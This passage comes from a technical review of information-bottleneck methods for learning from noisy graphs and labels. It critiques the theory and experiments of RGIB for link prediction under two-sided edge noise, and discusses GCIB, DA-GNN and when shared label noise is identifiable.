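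Correcting the brightness or cropping out the stamp works better than penalising the representation, because the network then has to treat photographs with and without the artefact alike. This requires knowing what the artefact is and removing it without also removing the information that identifies the species.

### Clicks and sensor readings

Recommendation systems have a similar problem when they use one record of behaviour to clean another. *GCIB* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses auxiliary actions such as clicks and views to help predict a target behaviour such as purchases, but many of these actions are irrelevant. In a preliminary test on shopping data from Tmall, the auxiliary actions alone gave the worst recommendations, and adding them to the target behaviour helped only slightly.

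For each auxiliary graph $G_k$ of users and items, GCIB learns a smaller graph $G'_k$. If $R$ is the record of target behaviour, the objective, written as a quantity to minimise, is

$$-I(R;G'_k) + \beta\, I(G'_k;G_k)$$

The method refines representations of the user and the item on the target behaviour, then uses them to compute the probability of keeping each click or view. In place of the compression term, it minimises a simpler measure of dependence between the representations from the two graphs. It removes unwanted edges before it computes the representations for each auxiliary behaviour. But the starting representations come from a graph of all the recorded actions, so unwanted edges can still influence the results somewhat.

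This makes sense if purchases are a reliable guide to what people want. But suppose a shop promotes a product on its front page, and the promotion produces both clicks and purchases from people who would not otherwise have chosen it. Those clicks help predict the purchases, so the objective favours keeping them. The paper's experiments support filtering out clicks that do not match the target behaviour, which is easier than correcting a bias that affects both clicks and purchases.

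In forecasting, inputs and targets can share noise simply because the same instrument records both. Suppose many weather stations report daily temperatures, and each thermometer has a constant error, and these errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree across stations. The true temperature varies around its seasonal average with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, and its correlation from one day to the next is 0.5. A network receives a station's past readings and learns to predict the next one.

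With a long enough history, the best prediction is half of today's true departure from the average plus all of the thermometer's error. The error accounts for 10% of the variance in the readings but 31% of the variance in the predictions, because it persists while the weather changes. If all the variables are Gaussian, the optimal representation at any useful β is this prediction with random noise added. Raising β adds more noise but doesn't change the ratio of weather to thermometer error.

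## Repairs for two-sided noise in link prediction

In their 2023 paper, Zhou and colleagues measured the damage from two-sided edge noise and proposed a repair, the robust graph information bottleneck (RGIB). RGIB keeps the prediction term but also limits how the representation depends on the input graph and on the observed targets. One of its two versions greatly raises scores on sparse graphs with random false edges, but the theory doesn't explain that gain. Neither version can reliably recognise errors with a common cause.

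### The RGIB principle

Let $\tilde{A}$ be the noisy input graph, $\tilde{Y}$ the observed targets and $Z$ (written $H$ in the paper) the representation of the edges that the network has to predict. The node features stay fixed and clean. GIB raises $I(Z;\tilde{Y})$ and limits $I(Z;\tilde{A})$, so it assumes that the targets contain no noise.

One might try to limit $I(Z;\tilde{Y})$ as well, but this is the prediction term. Training would then raise and restrict the same quantity, and the limit would remove information about true edges as readily as information about false ones. Zhou and colleagues instead start from $I(\tilde{A};\tilde{Y}|Z)$, the dependence between input and targets that remains once the representation is known. It splits up as follows:

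1. By definition, $I(Z;\tilde{A},\tilde{Y}) = H(Z) - H(Z|\tilde{A},\tilde{Y})$.
2. By the chain rule, $I(Z;\tilde{A},\tilde{Y}) = I(Z;\tilde{A}|\tilde{Y}) + I(Z;\tilde{Y})$.
3. Applying the chain rule to $I(\tilde{Y};\tilde{A},Z)$ in both orders gives $I(Z;\tilde{Y}) + I(\tilde{A};\tilde{Y}|Z) = I(\tilde{A};\tilde{Y}) + I(Z;\tilde{Y}|\tilde{A})$.
4. Using step 3 to replace $I(Z;\tilde{Y})$ in step 2, and setting the result equal to step 1, gives

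$$I(\tilde{A};\tilde{Y}|Z) = I(\tilde{A};\tilde{Y}) + I(Z;\tilde{Y}|\tilde{A}) + I(Z;\tilde{A}|\tilde{Y}) - H(Z) + H(Z|\tilde{A},\tilde{Y})$$

The data fix the first term on the right, and the paper treats the last as redundancy that training can minimise. RGIB limits the other three:

$$\min\; -I(Z;\tilde{Y}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \gamma_H^- < H(Z) < \gamma_H^+, \quad I(Z;\tilde{Y}|\tilde{A}) < \gamma_Y, \quad I(Z;\tilde{A}|\tilde{Y}) < \gamma_A$$

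The lower limit on $H(Z)$ is meant to prevent representation collapse, and the upper limit restricts capacity. The limit on $I(Z;\tilde{A}|\tilde{Y})$ restricts input information unrelated to the targets, much like the penalty in the conditional entropy bottleneck. The limit on $I(Z;\tilde{Y}|\tilde{A})$ restricts label information that did not come from the input.

### What the constraints can and cannot remove

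The decomposition is correct, but the constraint on $I(Z;\tilde{Y}|\tilde{A})$ has no effect for a network with fixed weights. Such a network computes $Z$ from the input alone, so this term is zero however noisy the targets are.

The constraint matters only if we account for training, which lets the labels influence the weights $w$. The input and the weights together determine $Z$, so $I(Z;\tilde{Y}|\tilde{A}) \le I(w;\tilde{Y}|\tilde{A})$. The right-hand side is the memorised label information that LIMIT tries to reduce. It excludes label errors that can be inferred from the input, so this constraint cannot remove shared noise.

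For a deterministic network with fixed weights, the decomposition also reduces to

$$I(\tilde{A};\tilde{Y}|Z) = I(\tilde{A};\tilde{Y}) - I(Z;\tilde{Y})$$

The left-hand side measures what the representation $Z$ leaves out, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as containing the noise patterns that the input and targets share. Reducing the left-hand side is therefore the same as raising the prediction term, which puts more of the shared noise into $Z$.

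In the date-stamp example, where every stamped photograph has the wrong label, the code for the species and the code for the observed label both have 1 bit of entropy, and neither has any information about the label beyond the input. The species code has 0.722 bits of information about the input beyond the observed label, while the observed-label code has none. The observed-label code therefore satisfies any limits that the species code satisfies, and its prediction term is larger, so exact RGIB never selects the species code over it.

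### RGIB-SSL: two altered views

The first version, RGIB-SSL, borrows from self-supervised learning, which trains a network on patterns in the data instead of labels. It makes two altered copies, or views, of the graph. If $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the representations of the same target edges in the two views, it minimises

$$-\lambda_s\big[I(Z_1;\tilde{Y}) + I(Z_2;\tilde{Y})\big] - \lambda_u\big[H(Z_1) + H(Z_2)\big] - \lambda_a I(Z_1;Z_2)$$

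The computable loss is $\lambda_s L_{cls} + \lambda_a R_{align} + \lambda_u R_{unif}$. The first part is the usual cross-entropy on the observed targets, averaged over the two views. The alignment loss compares the representation $z^1_e$ of an edge $e$ in the first view with that of the same edge, and of a random other edge $f$, in the second:

$$R_{align} = \sum_e \Big[p^+_e\,\|z^1_e - z^2_e\|^2 + p^-_e\big(m - \|z^1_e - z^2_f\|^2\big)\Big]$$

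Here $m$ is a constant. The weight $p^+_e$ is largest when the two representations of an edge are far apart, and $p^-_e$ is largest when two different edges are close together, so training concentrates on the hardest pairs. The uniformity loss spreads the representations out:

$$R_{unif} = \sum_{e,f}\Big[\exp\!\big(-\|z^1_e - z^1_f\|^2\big) + \exp\!\big(-\|z^2_e - z^2_f\|^2\big)\Big]$$

A training step goes as follows:

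1. Choose two operations at random, with random strengths. The options are to remove edges (each with a probability of up to 0.5), to mask whole columns of the node features, to drop individual feature values, or to change nothing.
2. Apply one operation to each copy of the graph and run the same network on both.
3. Compute the cross-entropy, alignment and uniformity losses.
4. Update the weights to reduce their weighted sum.

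The theory behind the alignment loss has the wrong sign. The paper's proposition says that a lower $I(Z_1;Z_2)$ limits the information about the input, because

$$I(Z_1;\tilde{A}_1) + I(Z_2;\tilde{A}_2) \le I(Z_1;Z_2) + I(\tilde{A}_1;\tilde{A}_2)$$

But the objective raises $I(Z_1;Z_2)$, and the alignment loss pulls the two representations of each edge together. If the inequality were true, it would be a reason not to use the alignment loss.

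The inequality is also false in general. The appendix derives it by assuming that $I(Z_1;Z_2) \ge I(Z_1;\tilde{A}_1)$, on the grounds that variables in the same representation space are more correlated. For fixed weights, $Z_1$ depends on the second view only through the first, so the data-processing inequality gives the reverse, $I(Z_1;Z_2) \le I(Z_1;\tilde{A}_1)$. For a counterexample to the original inequality, suppose each view independently drops a certain edge half the time, and the network outputs whether the edge is present. Each representation then contains 1 bit about its own view, so the left-hand side is 2 bits, but the right-hand side is zero because the views are independent.

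The proof for the uniformity loss has a smaller mistake, which is that it uses Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction. The corrected version is more useful, because it shows that a low loss guarantees a high value of the paper's entropy estimate. However, the corrected proof applies to pairs drawn from the whole set of edges, whereas the paper defines the loss on pairs with one positive and one negative edge. With such pairs, the loss would be lowest if the representations collapsed to two opposite points, one for all the positives and one for all the negatives.

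The method more likely works because alignment favours features that persist when the graph is randomly changed. Alignment also gives the network something to learn from each edge besides its observed label, which may make it memorise fewer false labels.

### RGIB-REP: choosing which edges to trust

The second version, RGIB-REP, selects a subset of the input edges, $S_A$, and a subset of the target edges, $S_Y$. It minimises

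$$-\lambda_s I(Z;S_Y) + \lambda_A I(S_A;\tilde{A}) + \lambda_Y I(S_Y;\tilde{Y})$$

In practice, a training step goes as follows:

1. The network runs on the full noisy graph and produces a representation $u_i$ for each node.
2. It scores every observed edge, whether input or target, as $P_{ij} = \text{sigmoid}(u_i^\top u_j)$.
3. It keeps each edge at random with probability $P_{ij}$, which gives $S_A$ and $S_Y$.
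4. The same network runs again on $S_A$ and predicts $S_Y$. Training reduces the loss $\lambda_s L_{cls} + \lambda_A R_A + \lambda_Y R_Y$.

The penalty on the input edges is the one from GIB-Bern, with $\tau$ as the prior probability:

$$R_A = \sum_{(i,j)\in\tilde{A}} D_{KL}\big[\text{Bern}(P_{ij})\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\tau)\big]$$

Here $\text{Bern}(p)$ is a yes-or-no choice with probability $p$ of yes, and $R_Y$ is the same sum over the target edges. As in GIB-Bern, only the prediction loss can separate true edges from false ones.

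To see how that might work, suppose the network could set the probability of each target freely and the prediction loss were a sum over the selected targets, with $\lambda_s = 1$. For a target with cross-entropy $\ell$ in nats, the best probability would be

$$P = \frac{\tau e^{-\ell/\lambda_Y}}{\tau e^{-\ell/\lambda_Y} + 1 - \tau}$$

With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\lambda_Y = 1$, the network would keep a target with a loss of 0.1 about 47% of the time and one with a loss of 3 about 5% of the time. It would discard most targets that are hard to predict, and randomly placed false edges tend to be among them.

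RGIB-REP's probabilities come from a scorer that has the same weights as the predictor, and both take the product of two node representations. The score is therefore the network's own prediction, made from the unfiltered graph, that the edge exists, so RGIB-REP relies more on edges that the network already predicts are likely.

Zhou and colleagues offer a theorem that the clean edges minimise the RGIB-REP objective. The theorem is circular because it assumes that the data contain a nearly clean subset and that this subset is the optimal solution. It also assumes that a network trained on the subset predicts its targets almost perfectly.

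The appendix proof does not fill the gap. It first replaces the selected targets with the clean ones to determine which input edges are best, then assumes a clean input to determine which targets are best. Each half assumes that the other side has no noise, but under two-sided noise both sides are noisy.

Even with clean targets, the proof requires the selected edges to contain no information about the graph beyond what the targets provide. A correct citation that doesn't help prediction would violate this, so the set of all clean edges is generally not optimal. The theorem also fails for some multipliers between 0 and 1, although it is stated for all of them. With $\lambda_A = 1$ and $\lambda_s = 0.5$, the penalty for a bit about the input is twice the reward for a bit about the target, so it is optimal to select edges without regard to the graph.

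### How much of the gain is resistance to noise

The table compares RGIB-SSL with standard training for a four-layer GCN, with no noise and with 60% two-sided noise. The scores are AUCs, and the drops are calculated from the unrounded scores.

| Graph | Standard, clean | RGIB-SSL, clean | Standard, noisy | RGIB-SSL, noisy | Standard, drop | RGIB-SSL, drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.869 | 0.926 | 0.697 | 0.834 | 0.172 | 0.092 |
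| Citeseer | 0.832 | 0.915 | 0.709 | 0.814 | 0.123 | 0.101 |
| Pubmed | 0.918 | 0.959 | 0.864 | 0.870 | 0.054 | 0.090 |
| Facebook | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.944 | 0.964 | 0.043 | 0.020 |
| Chameleon | 0.979 | 0.974 | 0.927 | 0.950 | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| Squirrel | 0.973 | 0.965 | 0.939 | 0.943 | 0.034 | 0.022 |

On Cora, RGIB-SSL leads standard training by 0.137 with noise and by 0.057 without it. On Citeseer, about four fifths of its lead under noise is already present on clean data. On Pubmed, noise lowers its score more than it lowers the score of standard training. Much of RGIB-SSL's apparent robustness on these three graphs therefore comes from predicting links better even without noise.

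Facebook, Chameleon and Squirrel have many more edges per node. On these datasets, RGIB-SSL is slightly worse than standard training on the clean versions and better on the noisy ones, so its advantage does come from resistance to noise. But the gains are only 0.004 to 0.023, and standard training's scores on Facebook and Chameleon varied by more than that between runs.

On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, RGIB-SSL is very resistant to random false targets, and nearly all the damage that remains comes from noise in the inputs. With 60% noise in the targets alone, it scored 0.924 on Cora, almost the same as on clean data, while standard training fell from 0.869 to 0.806. On Citeseer and Pubmed, it did slightly better with noisy targets than with clean ones. With noise in the inputs alone, its score on Cora fell to 0.842, close to its 0.834 with noise in both. On Citeseer, input noise lowered its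 score by 0.090, compared with 0.073 for standard training.

RGIB-REP's gains are smaller and less consistent. These are the scores for three kinds of four-layer network under 40% two-sided noise. The third, GraphSAGE, treats a node's own features separately from the average of its neighbours' features.

| Graph | Network | Standard | RGIB-REP | RGIB-SSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 0.742 | 0.797 | 0.855 |
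| Cora | GAT | 0.801 | 0.788 | 0.847 |
| Cora | GraphSAGE | 0.783 | 0.782 | 0.873 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 0.738 | 0.752 | 0.843 |
| Citeseer | GAT | 0.778 | 0.774 | 0.831 |
| Citeseer | GraphSAGE | 0.769 | 0.770 | 0.848 |

RGIB-SSL helps all three networks, but RGIB-REP clearly helps only the GCN. With a GCN at this noise level, RGIB-REP did slightly better than RGIB-SSL on the three denser graphs, with gains of 0.005 to 0.025 over standard training. Combining the two versions gave the best score only on Facebook.

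Both versions of RGIB also helped when Nettack added the false edges to the input graph before training. With 60% noise on Cora, standard training scored 0.701, RGIB-REP 0.761 and RGIB-SSL 0.805. As with GIB, an attack tailored to the method might do more damage.

### What the ablations and simpler networks suggest

Zhou and colleagues tested each method with parts of it removed, using a four-layer GraphSAGE network on Cora with 60% noise. The table gives the AUC for RGIB-SSL.

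| Version | Both sides noisy | Inputs only | Targets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.860 | 0.873 | 0.899 |
| Fixed alterations instead of random choice | 0.815 | 0.860 | 0.876 |
| No extra weight on hard pairs | 0.841 | 0.871 | 0.893 |
| No supervision | 0.748 | 0.781 | 0.782 |
| No alignment | 0.819 | 0.851 | 0.846 |
| No uniformity | 0.836 | 0.862 | 0.888 |

The noisy labels are still the most valuable part of the training signal. The alignment loss is meant as a proxy for the limit on input information, but removing it does more than twice as much harm with noisy targets (0.053) as with noisy inputs (0.022). This is consistent with the idea that the loss reduces memorisation.

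For RGIB-REP, removing the selection of input edges lowered the score from 0.761 to 0.752, and removing the selection of targets lowered it to 0.753. Keeping the selection of input edges but removing the penalty on them lowered the score to 0.736, which was worse than not selecting them at all.

Reducing the GCN from four layers to two did better than either method on most graphs. With 60% two-sided noise, a two-layer GCN with standard training beat the four-layer GCN with RGIB-SSL on every graph except Cora, scoring 0.825 against 0.814 on Citeseer and 0.914 against 0.870 on Pubmed. RGIB-SSL can still improve a shallow network. With 40% noise, it raised the two-layer GCN's score from 0.843 to 0.900 on Cora and from 0.836 to 0.896 on Citeseer. But comparing methods only on four-layer GCNs exaggerates the need for a special defence.

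An independent benchmark, *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (Li, Shomer and colleagues, 2023), found that earlier papers often reported scores that were too low for ordinary methods because they had tuned them poorly. On clean Cora, the benchmark's tuned GCN with at most three layers reached an AUC of 0.950, compared with 0.926 for RGIB-SSL. The two studies may have split the data differently, so the gap is only a rough guide.

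A network that used only the node features scored 0.953. False input edges cannot affect such a network, so it is an important missing baseline for Cora. It also exceeded RGIB-SSL's clean scores on Citeseer and Pubmed.

Li and colleagues also criticise the usual test, in which a network must tell true edges from random pairs of nodes. Random pairs are easy to reject because the nodes are usually unrelated. This weakness matters even more for shared noise. A network that had learned to predict one author's citations for another would lose very little AUC, because random pairs would almost never include those mistakes.

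### Would either method notice a common cause?

In the earlier example, a biology paper was credited with 40 of a physicist's citations because of a surname mix-up, with 20 in the input and 20 in the targets. RGIB-SSL's strongest edge removal leaves about ten of the 20 false input links in a view, and the chance of removing all 20 is about one in a million. Both views therefore contain the same misleading pattern, and the alignment loss rewards the network for representing it consistently.

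RGIB-REP has a more direct problem, because it can train on false targets that the network has learned to score highly. If the network learns from the false inputs to give each of the 20 false targets a score of 0.9, it keeps about 18 of them for training, which then raises their scores further. An isolated false edge with a score of 0.2 would be kept only one time in five. The papers' vocabularies might reveal the mistake before the network has learned the pattern, but the method doesn't ensure this.

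The RGIB experiments place false edges at random, so they do not test such a case. The closest later work, *Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* (In, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), considers noise that starts in the node features and spreads. On a social network, for example, a fake profile attracts followers who would otherwise have no interest in the user, and the resulting links put people in the wrong communities. In link prediction, one fake profile can produce false edges in both the inputs and the targets.

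Their method, DA-GNN, models this chain of causes and tries to infer the clean graph and labels behind the observed ones. If $\hat{p}_{ij}$ is the inferred strength of an edge and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of the two nodes' features, its loss for an observed edge is

$$\big(\theta\hat{p}_{ij} + (1-\theta)s_{ij} - t_{ij}\big)^2$$

The target $t_{ij}$ lies between 0.9 and 1 and is lower for edges that were hard for the network to predict early in training. When two nodes are similar, their similarity already accounts for part of the edge, so $\hat{p}_{ij}$ can be lower. GCNJaccard and RM-GIB do the opposite and treat edges between similar nodes as more reliable. Lowering $\hat{p}_{ij}$ for similar nodes suits data with fake profiles, but it also weakens genuine links between similar people.

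In and colleagues tested link prediction on two product networks built from Amazon reviews, with simulated fake reviews. On car products, the noise lowered DA-GNN's AUC from 0.882 to 0.736. GraphGLOW, which they describe as assuming a noise-free graph, scored 0.748. On garden products, DA-GNN had the best score with noise, 0.924, but the noise barely affected it or several other methods, so that test provides little evidence about robustness.

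Neither these tests nor the node-classification baselines in *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* included RGIB, so its resistance to errors with a common cause remains untested.

### Information that makes shared noise identifiable

A better loss cannot solve the problem by itself. For an input $x$ with two possible classes, even unlimited data can determine only one number, the probability of observing one label rather than the other. That number depends on three unknowns: the probability of the true class and the error rate for each class. The data alone therefore cannot distinguish mislabelled dark dogs from dark cats. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) describes the error rates as unidentifiable without some constraint.

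Assumptions about how the data arise can supply the constraint. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) assumes that the true label helps to produce the image, so the structure of the images gives information about the labels. DA-GNN applies a similar approach to graphs. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) divides the input into a part that determines the true label and a part that contributes to the error. It proves that the error rates are identifiable if one can recover the second part, and it uses reliable examples as partly observed clean labels.

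A trusted subset is more direct, but it must include some of the affected examples. In the dark photographs, a tenth of the images are mislabelled dogs, so 50 trusted labels chosen at random would include about five of them. The surname mix-up is much harder to find. If it adds 40 false citations to Cora's 5,278 edges, checking 100 random edges would miss all 40 of them 47% of the time. Checking papers with many links outside their own field would be more efficient. Another option is to record a confidence score for each label, which *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) uses to make this kind of noise tractable.

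Repeated labels can also work. *InstanT* (2023) gives a theorem that three noisy labels for an example are necessary and sufficient to identify its error rates, if each label is informative. With two classes, three independent sources give as many free probabilities as there are unknowns. The eight possible combinations of labels have seven free probabilities, and the seven unknowns are the probability of the true class and two error rates per source. Two sources give only three free probabilities for five unknowns.

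The sources must make their mistakes independently. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) uses the noisy labels of related classes as extra sources and proves that three labels are not enough if the two extra ones are still dependent once the true label is known. Three citation databases that copied the same faulty index would have this problem.

Network scientists have used repeated observations in the same way. In a study of which people were physically near each other, *Network structure from rich but noisy data* (2017) estimated that more than a fifth of the observed links were false and that a single day's data missed 58% of the true ones. Repeated observations still allowed most links to be inferred reliably. According to *Estimation of subgraph density in noisy networks* (2018), two observations of the same network are enough to estimate one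 error rate if the other is already known. An earlier method needed three copies of one network, and *Inference for subgraph densities in noisy dynamic networks* (2026) extends it to successive snapshots of a changing network.

These methods treat errors as independent, but a recurring surname mix-up causes the same error every time. The faulty index reports a link between the affected papers whether or not one exists. *On the reconstruction limits of complex networks* (2025) shows that an edge cannot be reconstructed when an observation is equally likely whether or not the edge exists, so more copies of the same index would not help.

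A second, independent database would help even if we didn't estimate any error rates. Suppose the input edges come from the index that confuses surnames, and the targets come from one that identifies authors by a unique number. The second index still makes mistakes, but if the input carries no information about them, $I(\tilde{A};\tilde{Y}|Y) = 0$, and the noise is class-conditional instead of shared. With enough data and reversible errors, the minimal sufficient representation is then the same as for clean targets, and the network can learn that the false input links do not predict real ones.
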